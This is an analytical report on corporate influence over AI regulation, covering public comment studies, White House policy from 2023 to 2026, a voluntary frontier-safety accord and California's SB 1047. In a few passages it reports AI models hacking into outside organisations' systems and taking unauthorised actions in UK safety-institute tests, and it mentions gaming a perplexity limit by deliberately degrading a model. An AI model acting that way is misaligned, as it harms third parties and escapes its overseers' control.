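A business comment of typical length contains about 4 citations, and a comment of that length from a civil-society organisation contains about 9. The group ratio is 1 for businesses and 2.32 for civil-society organisations, so the second figure is 4.01 × 2.32.

| Commenter | Group ratio | Citations in a comment of typical length |
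|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil-society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

Companies cited just over half as many sources per word as civil-society groups did, and they relied heavily on websites. Civil-society groups cited research articles more than three times as often as companies did, and universities cited them about eight times as often as companies.

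Commenters of every kind cited their own work, but 38 organisations, 5% of the commenters in this part of the analysis, made 54.8% of all self-citations. They averaged about 55 each, while the rest averaged about two. The group consisted of 13 civil-society organisations, 10 companies, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions. If repeating its own material gives an organisation influence over officials, that influence is not limited to companies.

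These results weaken the claim that companies capture AI regulators through written comments alone. They don't refute it, partly because the comparison holds length constant, while Wagner's theory is about volume. Businesses submitted 709 comments, more than any other group. Companies also speak through trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as companies did. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two divide the work, with associations making the legal case.

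Citations are also an imperfect measure of how much information a submission provides. A developer that tells an agency how its model behaved in an internal test may cite nothing, because nobody else has the data. Under a count of citations, the submission would appear to lack evidence, even though the agency depends on the company for that information.

The study can't show whether any comment had an effect, partly because many of the 40 dockets have not led to a regulation that could be compared with what commenters wanted. Tran and colleagues also didn't examine what each citation was for. Research on other subjects suggests that an agency's reply to a comment isn't reliable evidence of influence. Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies mention comments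 partly to protect their rules in court.

### What businesses and other groups want

The European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI used a questionnaire, which makes it easier to compare groups' preferences. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analyses 505 responses from organisations in the EU, about 40% of them from businesses. Respondents rated six concerns from 1 to 5, including danger to safety, discrimination and breaches of fundamental rights. They also rated the importance of six mandatory requirements, such as human oversight and good training data. The figures below are a statistical model's estimates of each group's average ratings.

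| Respondents | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than other respondents and wanted weaker rules, but they still rated mandatory requirements as important, so European business as a whole did not oppose all regulation, at least in 2020. Separate analyses of each question gave similar results, so there is no sign that businesses emphasized safety to downplay discrimination.

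Technology companies supported mandatory requirements about as much as other businesses did. They seemed somewhat less concerned about AI, but the difference could be due to chance. The gap between businesses and other groups was wider in countries with stronger AI industries. This fits the idea that companies resist rules more when they have more to lose, but campaigners in those countries may also have seen more of AI's harms.

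A company can easily call human oversight "very important" in a questionnaire and later fight any definition of it that costs money. In its written comments, Digital Europe, which represents the digital industry, asked the Commission to avoid "burdensome requirements". The consultation took place more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and none of the questions Tallberg and colleagues used covered open-weight models or loss of control over AI. The responses are useful mainly as a record of what businesses wanted before anyone had drafted the AI Act.

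In early 2025, the White House asked for comments on its AI Action Plan and published 10,068 replies. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of them closely and used a language model to classify all 10,068. Technology companies mostly asked for light regulation and support in competing with other countries. Google, Meta and OpenAI wanted federal law to override state AI laws. Civil-society groups wanted enforceable protections. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, for example, listed denied loans, wrongful arrests and lost job opportunities among the harms AI had already caused, and asked for bias audits with legal force.

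Companies disagreed most about catastrophic risk and open weights, so officials had no single industry position to follow on these issues. Anthropic was the main exception to the industry's silence on safety. It asked the government to require tests of powerful models if there was evidence that they posed critical national security risks. It also wanted controls on the spread of powerful models, whereas Meta opposed export controls on open weights, arguing that such controls would help China.

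The totals in *The People Have Spoken* are less informative than its close reading. Carvão, a former IBM executive, and his colleagues put 9,318 comments under "civil society", a category that includes every private individual, every trade association and large companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase. An average for the whole category doesn't show how these groups' views differ.

Individuals who write to the government often have different priorities from organisations. The AI company Imbue analysed the comments that individuals sent to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, which had asked how to hold AI systems accountable. Most were negative, and they focused far more on job loss and copyright than on discrimination or uncontrollable AI, although much of the dispute over AI policy is about whether fairness or catastrophic risk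 matters more. The commenters aren't representative of the public, since artists and writers had a strong reason to comment.

### Whether officials answered

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined three consultations and the documents governments published afterwards. They recorded who took part and looked for signs that officials had used what they heard.

| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
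|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | Roadmap for ethical AI | Open-weight models |
| Open for comment | 1 June–4 August 2023 | 29 January–6 February 2024 | 20 February–27 March 2024 |
| Comments received | 510 (447 published) | 73 | 326 |
| From individuals | 36% | 1% | 74% |
| From companies | 24% | 25% | 9% |
| From academia and research bodies | 15% | 58% | 8% |
| From non-profits | 14% | 4% | 5% |

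The percentages for Australia cover only the published comments, and Colombia's company figure covers the private sector generally. Companies did not dominate in any of the three countries. How a government ran its consultation probably mattered more to who took part. Colombia's science ministry allowed about a week for replies and didn't attach the draft roadmap to its announcement, and most of the replies came from academics. Australia allowed two months and held 11 smaller meetings and a virtual town hall with 345 participants. During those two months, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients, and its report may have encouraged Australians to respond.

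Aaronson and Moreno concluded that all three governments acknowledged the comments but none was responsive to them. This treats very different performances as equal. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed, with the draft's structure and content intact and no changes marked. The ministry told the researchers that its staff had analysed the comments and added relevant ones, but the roadmap doesn't show which. Australia published an interim response that matched concerns to planned measures, including a temporary expert group to design AI safeguards. It replied to points from the software company Salesforce, an insurance trade body and an anonymous individual. That is at least a partial answer, though it doesn't prove that the comments changed the government's plans.

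The American case shows how hard it is to judge responsiveness from documents. The NTIA said it had listened to concerns about open-weight models but gave few details, and its July 2024 report didn't explain how comments had influenced it. The report advised against restricting open weights for the time being, which was roughly what anonymous commenters, who strongly favoured openness, had wanted. Several large companies wanted the same thing, but the fact that the outcome suited Meta doesn't show that it was capture rather than responsiveness to the public.

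*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the 2025 comments with the AI Action Plan, using software that groups words into topics to find which were common in each group's comments and in the plan. Individuals wrote about AI's effects on life, while other groups were more concerned with how AI is developed. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's topics of security, policies and development, and individuals' concerns were less prominent.

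This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing whose priorities reached a policy document, but it has two weaknesses as evidence of influence. First, two documents can share a topic without agreeing. A plan that discussed export controls at length would match Anthropic's letter and Meta's equally well, although the two companies wanted opposite things. Second, a government plan is bound to share more words with a company's policy proposals than with an illustrator's account of losing work.

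The other weakness is that the White House had chosen its direction before it read any comments. According to NITRD, the federal office that collected the replies, the White House's request for information said the plan would enhance American "AI dominance" and prevent "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies. Tech Brew (2025) noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all framed their proposals in terms of national security, and that OpenAI's 15-page letter used the word "freedom" 22 times. The companies may have been repeating the administration's priorities, hoping to get something in return. In that case, the plan would resemble their letters even if nobody in the White House had read them.

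### Concerns that drop out

Job loss and the use of creative work without permission are the clearest examples of concerns that many people raise but that later receive less attention. Both were prominent in individuals' comments to the NTIA and appeared again in 2025. Carvão and colleagues found 463 comments so hostile to AI that the model could assign them only one outlook. Many of these called AI's use of copyrighted work theft or predicted job losses. The Action Plan gave such concerns less space than it gave the private sector's.

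One likely reason is that these letters rarely contain a proposal that an official could adopt. Researchers also filter them out. Tran and colleagues excluded short comments, most of them from individuals, and near-identical letters, such as those from an animation artist and a small-business owner who both objected to special copyright exceptions for AI companies. Carvão and colleagues had their model discard 485 comments as unserious, vague or off-topic, including one that called AI a "huckster scam". Each choice makes sense for its study, but together they cause the research to understate how many people simply don't want the technology.

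Discrimination fades in a different way, because it has professional advocates who do make specific proposals. The word "bias" survived, but its meaning changed. The Leadership Conference used it to mean unequal treatment by lenders, employers and the police. President Trump's order of January 2025, which commissioned the Action Plan, called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". An agency could follow that instruction without auditing a hiring tool, and software that matches vocabulary could treat the two meanings as the same.

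Concerns about catastrophic risk seem more likely to stay on the government's agenda when advocates can present them as a security problem. Anthropic's request for testing matched an aim the White House already had. A pause in development matched no such aim, and Senator Blumenthal dismissed the idea even though two witnesses at the hearing had called for one. Support for open weights was the easiest position to advance because both large companies and anonymous individuals asked for it.

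None of this establishes that companies caused the other concerns to be left out. The administration's own aims would explain much of the pattern even if no company had written a letter. Better evidence would be a specific request that a company made in March 2025 and that appeared in the final plan, but not in the January order or officials' earlier speeches.

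## Case history: White House AI policy from 2023 to 2026

The White House changed direction on AI twice between 2023 and 2026, first when Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden and again about 15 months later. Each time, some companies got what they had asked for and others did not, which helps to separate what technologists wanted from what officials already meant to do.

### Biden's commitments and executive order

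In July 2023 Biden hosted seven companies that had made voluntary promises about AI safety. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to let outside experts test new models for biological and cyber risks before release, to guard unreleased model weights against theft, and to develop labels for AI-generated content. They also agreed to report on their models' effects on fairness and to research bias and privacy. The promise about weights covered only unreleased ones, so Meta could sign it three days after publishing the weights of Llama 2.

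Nobody could enforce these promises, and companies kept them unevenly. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored the public conduct of the 16 companies that had signed by 2024. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, though some of them may have had good security that they didn't describe in public.

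Biden made part of this compulsory in an executive order of October 2023. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, more than any known model had used at the time, had to tell the Commerce Department how they were protecting the weights and what their safety tests had found. In the same order, Biden told agencies to issue guidance to landlords, benefits programmes and federal contractors on preventing discrimination by algorithms. Officials who worried about bioweapons therefore also worked on tenant screening, which suggests that attention to one does not necessarily crowd out the other. The discrimination provisions were weaker, however, because they mostly gave landlords advice instead of imposing a legal duty like the reporting requirement for developers.

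Politico reported in December 2023 that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had helped draft the reporting rules. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, which also paid for congressional fellows. This shows a known preference and a channel to the officials making the decision. But RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked in Biden's White House before joining RAND, and his former colleagues may have wanted the same rules anyway.

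NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, attacked the order as red tape that would keep new competitors out of the market, so it is hard to see the order as favoring large developers. Google and Meta had both signed the voluntary commitments a few months earlier. This fits Yew and Judge's account, in which companies welcome safety measures until they become binding, although a trade association doesn't speak for every member on every point.

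### Repeal and the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026), his administration also cancelled the requirement to share safety test results with the government. Investors such as Marc Andreessen wanted lighter rules, but Trump already favoured repeal and had promised it at a rally in December 2023, seven months before Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed him. In their 2024 platform, Republicans complained that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas".

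The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The *2025 AI Action Plan* entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, summarises it as a plan to remove regulations, support open-source AI, retrain workers and protect against deepfakes. The plan also covers biosecurity and testing models for threats to national security. Fairness was the one priority officials set out to reduce. They planned to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies.

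Companies were probably not the main cause of those deletions. The framework was voluntary, so a company that disliked its advice on bias could already ignore it. David Sacks, one of the plan's three signatories, had long complained about "woke AI", but so had much of his party, and it is not obvious how his investments would benefit from the deletions.

Meta and other companies backed the plan's support for open-weight models, but that support also had other causes. Biden's Commerce Department had advised against restricting open weights a year earlier, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model, which gave officials a reason to want American ones. Meta itself was becoming less keen. A week after the plan came out, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company would need to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

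### The fight over state laws

Large companies and investors pursued federal preemption of state AI laws more openly than any other policy, and Congress has repeatedly refused it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Andreessen Horowitz and several of the largest technology companies favoured the moratorium, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed it in the New York Times.

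Senator Ted Cruz tried to save the measure by tying it to federal money for broadband. He then negotiated a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a fellow Republican, that would have spared laws on child safety and on artists' voices and likenesses. Blackburn dropped the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. But IAPP's *As US President Trump signs state AI executive order, legal questions remain* describes opposition from both parties to any limit on state laws without a federal standard to replace them.

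Cruz and Blackburn's draft exemptions suggest which issues took priority. The senators negotiated exemptions for laws protecting children and musicians, but nobody secured a similar exemption for laws against algorithmic discrimination or laws on frontier models.

After preemption failed in Congress, its supporters turned to the president. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and restricted broadband grants for states whose laws his officials judged unacceptable, according to Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting 'cumbersome' state AI regulation* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) called the order a win for technology leaders who had pressed for preemption.

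The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, in consultation with the special adviser for AI and crypto, then Sacks. The list had to include any law that makes AI models "alter their truthful outputs" (Federal Register, 2025). The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) noted that Trump singled out a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. The reasoning is that if a lender's model accurately predicts that one group repays less often, correcting it for fairness makes it less truthful. Supporters of such laws would reply that judging an applicant by a group average can be unfair even if the average is accurate. Trump also wanted Congress to pass a national law, and he asked his advisers to have it leave state child-safety laws alone, a protection that fairness laws again lacked.

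An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has to win in court or persuade Congress. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress was still at an impasse at the end of September 2026. Trump still opposed federal legislation on AI safety, while states went on passing narrower laws, particularly on chatbots and automated decisions. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus had been hard to reach. Companies that wanted a single light national rule still don't have one after nearly two years under a sympathetic president.

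### The order Trump postponed

The second change of direction began in spring 2026. In May, the White House was preparing to check the most powerful models before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A new class of models could find security flaws very quickly and precisely. The first was Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had withheld from the public for safety reasons.

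Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May, with AI executives invited to the Oval Office. He cancelled the ceremony after an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks, who had left his White House job two months earlier. Lennett (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he cancelled because he didn't want a "blocker" on America's lead over China. He signed a revised version on 2 June.

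BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, found two notable differences between the draft and signed versions of the order, both of which are public knowledge. One was a formality about which Commerce Department official other officials would consult. The other was how long the government could examine a new model before the developer gave it to selected partners. The draft allowed up to 90 days, some industry officials had asked for 14, and the signed order allowed up to 30.

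This decision comes closer than any other in the period to the proof that Carpenter and Moss ask for. Industry officials had stated a preference, several people had a direct line to the president, and the text moved most of the way towards that preference. It is less clear whether the public lost anything. Thirty days may be too short to test whether a model can help with a complicated cyberattack, but taking part was voluntary under both versions, so a developer could have offered only a week under either.

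BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the change "a minor win for the tech industry". He thought Sacks had won on timing but "lost the war", because Trump then signed practically the same document. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico describing the shorter window as the industry's latest victory. Cooksey's reading fits the order's text better, because the government still sets the standard for which models the reviews cover, an arrangement some companies had complained about.

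The industry did not agree about the order either. Anthropic called it an important step, and OpenAI and Google also praised it, according to Newsday. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed it too, but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year".

The oversight that the administration restored was narrower than what it had removed. Under the June order, officials use a classified process to decide whether a model's cyber capabilities are advanced enough to make it a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, makes the final decision. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology could have had that role. The administration did not restore the civil rights duties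 from Biden's policy. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) judged that the new policy focused on cybersecurity and national security rather than broader AI safety.

### Private rules for model reviews

In August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to settle how the reviews would work. The companies agreed to a framework that the administration doesn't plan to publish. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes the framework based on accounts from people familiar with it. It reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, but one of Nolan's sources said officials had not clearly defined either term. A developer can give the government a nearly finished model to examine for up to 30 days, during which the company's employees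 may have only limited access to it.

The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, and it is not clear whom this helps. Their developers avoid a delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The exclusion also applies to the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. An open-weight developer designing the framework in its own interest would probably have included the option of a review, but companies that work with open weights told Nolan they didn't know whether they had that option.

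People on opposite sides of the regulation debate complained about the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, objected that only technology companies knew what was in the rulebook. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually argues against regulation, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to do the work in public. None of these critics could find out what the existing rules were or what each company had asked for.

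By October the Commerce Department was running the reviews and had used them for leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Curi's sources. Few people outside the government and those companies know whether a review has ever changed or delayed a release.

### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Trump also calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his new name for AI. It is 308 words long, and asks each company to set up four layers of control:

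1. internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as their developers intend, during training and in use;
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

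*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes the controls, the first of which applies to "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and to making sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord's text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

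News outlets quoted or summarised the opening, all four controls and these closing promises, and in a clear change from 2023, none of those passages mentions discrimination, privacy, labour or open-weight models. The words "areas like" allow a company to monitor its models for bias too, but nothing requires it to, and an auditor hired to check the controls would check only those the company has.

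| | Commitments of July 2023 | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and cyber threats | Tests before release | Monitoring in training and use |
| Outside scrutiny | Tests by independent experts | External auditor or evaluator |
| Role for company boards | None | Independent committee |
| Theft of model weights | Protection for unreleased weights | Nothing reported |
| Discrimination and privacy | Research and public reporting | Nothing reported |
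| Labels for AI-generated content | Yes | Nothing reported |

Companies seem to have written at least the core of the accord. Zuckerberg told reporters that the leaders had drafted a list of principles, including internal reviews and outside audits, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. An industry that drafts the standards for its own conduct has very direct influence. But this is one participant's brief account, and it doesn't show which company proposed which control, whether officials asked for a short list, or whether anyone proposed a line on discrimination that was rejected.

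The signatories shared few other interests. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei, who had called for slower development, said the accord was only "a start". Zuckerberg used the same word, while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership, as though the work were done. All six gained a way to show concern about safety without taking on a new legal duty. The accord puts no burden on smaller companies, so it does nothing to shut out rivals. The theory that companies offer technical safety work in place of law fits the accord much better than the theory that they use fears of catastrophe to build barriers against competitors.

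### The case for self-policing

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and gave two practical reasons for relying on it. He said that companies would be "policing each other" because a company's survival depends on avoiding a disaster, and that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to get into. The second reason is a version of information capture put forward by the government itself, in which officials leave the checking to companies because companies have the knowledge. It also conflicts with the Commerce Department's reviews, in which outsiders examine the models.

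Curi describes a more developed argument from Scott Kupor and other officials, who believe that outside audits and direct reports to boards carry consequences under securities law comparable to those of ordinary regulation. Their reasoning is presumably that once an auditor has told directors about a serious flaw, the directors can't plead ignorance, and investors can sue if the company has misled them about it.

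This could work quite well for a listed company whose share price would fall after an accident. It is weaker for OpenAI, which in September put off selling shares to the public and so doesn't have to make the regular disclosures required of a listed company. Another limitation is that securities law protects investors. If a company's product harms a teenager or helps a landlord reject Black tenants, shareholders may have nothing to sue over as long as the company tells them the truth about it.

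The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more positive than most outside observers. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path to a self-regulation standard, though one that left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. David Robinson, who had recently left a senior safety job at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that the accord was "no substitute for hard law". A New York Times report published on the day of the signing supports his argument. It said that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team is of little use if executives can ignore it, which may be why the accord has a fourth layer.

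### The task force

Trump announced a task force on 4 October and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and how the federal government should respond. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice-president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks as members. Andrew Ferguson, a vice-chair, is the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, so at least one of the task force's leaders has professional reasons to think about deployment harms.

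Curi describes two camps: Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, who encouraged the model reviews, and Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael, who are wary of new rules. Kupor denied that the president and his staff differed on the main aim, "we need to win". He suggested that AI regulation might end up divided among existing agencies.

The camps disagree about how much to regulate, and much less about what. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force commissioned a study of risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs and whose members are nearly all from industry. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, lists its three subjects:

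- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses;
- control of models, and accountability for them.

This is a plain example of agenda-setting, since a council asked about three risks will report on those three. "Accountability" might cover a chatbot that harms a child, but job loss and discrimination have no obvious place in the study. The task force, led by an intelligence chief, chose the subjects. The council's business members will have a good deal of say over the findings, but nothing in Gold's account suggests that they chose what to study.

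### Proposals to slow down

On 30 November, while the task force was still working, leaders of the two best-known AI developers proposed going further than the accord. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, partly because a company can continue smaller experiments while it waits.

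Sam Altman and Brockman of OpenAI proposed the same day that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each limit, and the limits would move over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to each of the n words that actually come next in a passage, then

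perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but made three objections. First, perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Second, it is easy to game, for example by deliberately making a model worse at predicting the test passages. Third, a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to complete tasks. This training can make a model much better at hacking or biology without improving its text prediction, so the limit would not address a large source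 of danger.

These are strong objections to the measure, but they don't refute the idea of agreed limits. Kaplan and Pachocki both work for companies that would be subject to the limits, and each company might prefer a measure that makes its own methods look good, but outsiders can test the arguments without knowing their motives. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities could check a perplexity limit. Deciding whether a model is better than people at AI research takes far more judgement, and most of the people qualified to judge work for the companies.

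The proposals fit poorly with the suspicion that warnings of catastrophe are meant to keep out competitors, because a limit on the most capable models would restrict the leading companies first and give everyone else time to catch up. Critics quoted by the Associated Press suspected that the two chief executives had called for a slowdown in September to please investors before selling shares and to protect themselves if the midterm elections went badly for the industry. The November proposals came after the elections, so the second motive can't explain them. Both proposals concern only catastrophic risk, and neither would do anything about a biased hiring program.

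### The deadlines of 3 December

Three days later, the task force met the accord's six signatories, with SpaceX now representing Musk's AI business. The White House then published dates for the promises. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets them out.

| What each company promised | By when |
|---|---|
| Setting up its own team to check that models are safe | End of 2026 |
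| Hiring an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
| Announcing a plan and timetable for technical controls | End of 2026 |
| Putting minimum internal standards for those controls into force | End of January 2027 |
| Convening an independent board committee to review compliance (an aim only) | End of January 2027 |

The accord's dates make it easier to check. In January, for example, anyone will be able to ask whether Meta has hired an auditor. But the companies have set no date for an auditor to finish its work, and each company will write the minimum standards it must then meet. They also promised only to try to hold the board meeting. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House wording, which says each company "will aim to have" its committee meet. The government asked all six companies for weaker measures than the leaders of two of them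 had just called for. The list includes no limit on capabilities of the kind OpenAI had proposed on the Monday, and no pause like Anthropic's.

### Why the White House turned to safety

Technologists were certainly involved in the change, but at least four other causes compete with them.

Security incidents are the strongest explanation for the accord. In the months before it, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Mascellino links the accord's wording about models that hack to those disclosures. Companies have little reason to invent such embarrassing incidents, and some evidence also came from outside the industry. Nolan reported that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in its own tests in July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. The institute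 had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the number doesn't show how often such actions occur in ordinary use, but the results do show that the danger was not just marketing.

Most of the incidents came to light too late to explain the June order. Mythos and the security agencies are a better explanation. The order gave the central decision to the NSA's director. A national security memorandum followed four days later, and *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) treats it as part of the same turn toward caution. Information capture is a real possibility here, because the government first learned what Mythos could do from Anthropic, the company that made it. Relying on Anthropic's word alone would have been a serious weakness, but the NSA employs some of the world's best hackers, who can judge claims about hacking for themselves.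 Officials would be much less able to judge a company's claims about loss of control over AI.

Public fear of AI was strong by September. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the accord, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The midterm elections were five weeks away, and local anger about data centres was a problem for Republicans. These pressures help to explain why Trump wanted a public ceremony, but they explain the accord's contents less well. The accord covers hacking, biology and chemistry, whereas a document written to calm voters might have covered electricity bills, jobs or children. The policy also continued after the campaign, since the task force set its deadlines a month after the vote.

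Company influence is clearest in the form the policy took. Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg delayed the June order, and the review window shrank. Executives drafted principles that remained voluntary and negotiated over the model reviews in private. Brockman and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC aligned with Trump, and such gifts may have helped keep relations friendly. The White House still took up catastrophic risk, although several of the same people had tried to prevent this in May.

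Fairness is different because the White House dropped it before turning to safety. Trump revoked the civil-rights duties Biden had imposed in January 2025, while his administration was also dismantling the rules on catastrophic risk. Officials' later attention to cyberattacks and bioweapons therefore can't have displaced fairness, though it may have made fairness harder to restore.

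## Case history: state laws on frontier models, discrimination and open weights

State legislatures leave better records of how they make AI policy than the White House does. They publish their drafts, and many of the letters companies sent them are also public, so anyone can compare what a company asked for with what it got. California and New York passed laws on catastrophic risk, and Colorado passed a law on discrimination.

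### How California amended SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the California Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. The bill covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, roughly ten times as many as any model had used at the time, and more than $100 million of computing power. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for instance from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

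Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which works on catastrophic risk. The California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade associations opposed the bill. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill's duties "not onerous" in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), partly because developers already claimed to carry out similar risk assessments.

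One of the Chamber's objections made the bill stricter, which the Chamber can't have wanted. An early draft exempted developers who could show, before training, that their model would have no dangerous capabilities. The Chamber pointed out that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The committee agreed and removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to comply.

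Anthropic had more success. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as written, and listed the changes that would win its support. Wiener amended the bill three weeks later. The table compares Anthropic's requests with the bill that passed. It draws on the bill's text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), and on *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which is a list of the amendments compiled by Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors.

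| Before the August amendments | Anthropic's objection | Bill as passed |
|---|---|---|
| New state division to oversee developers | Vague powers and no experience of building frontier models | Dropped; an existing agency took over its main duties |
| Fines for a poor safety plan before any harm | Nobody yet knows which practices work best | Fines only after harm or when danger is imminent |
| Tests specified before training | Impractical when training lasts for months | Tests recorded before release |
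| Certificates signed under penalty of perjury | Not essential to the bill's aims | Dropped; an ordinary signed statement |
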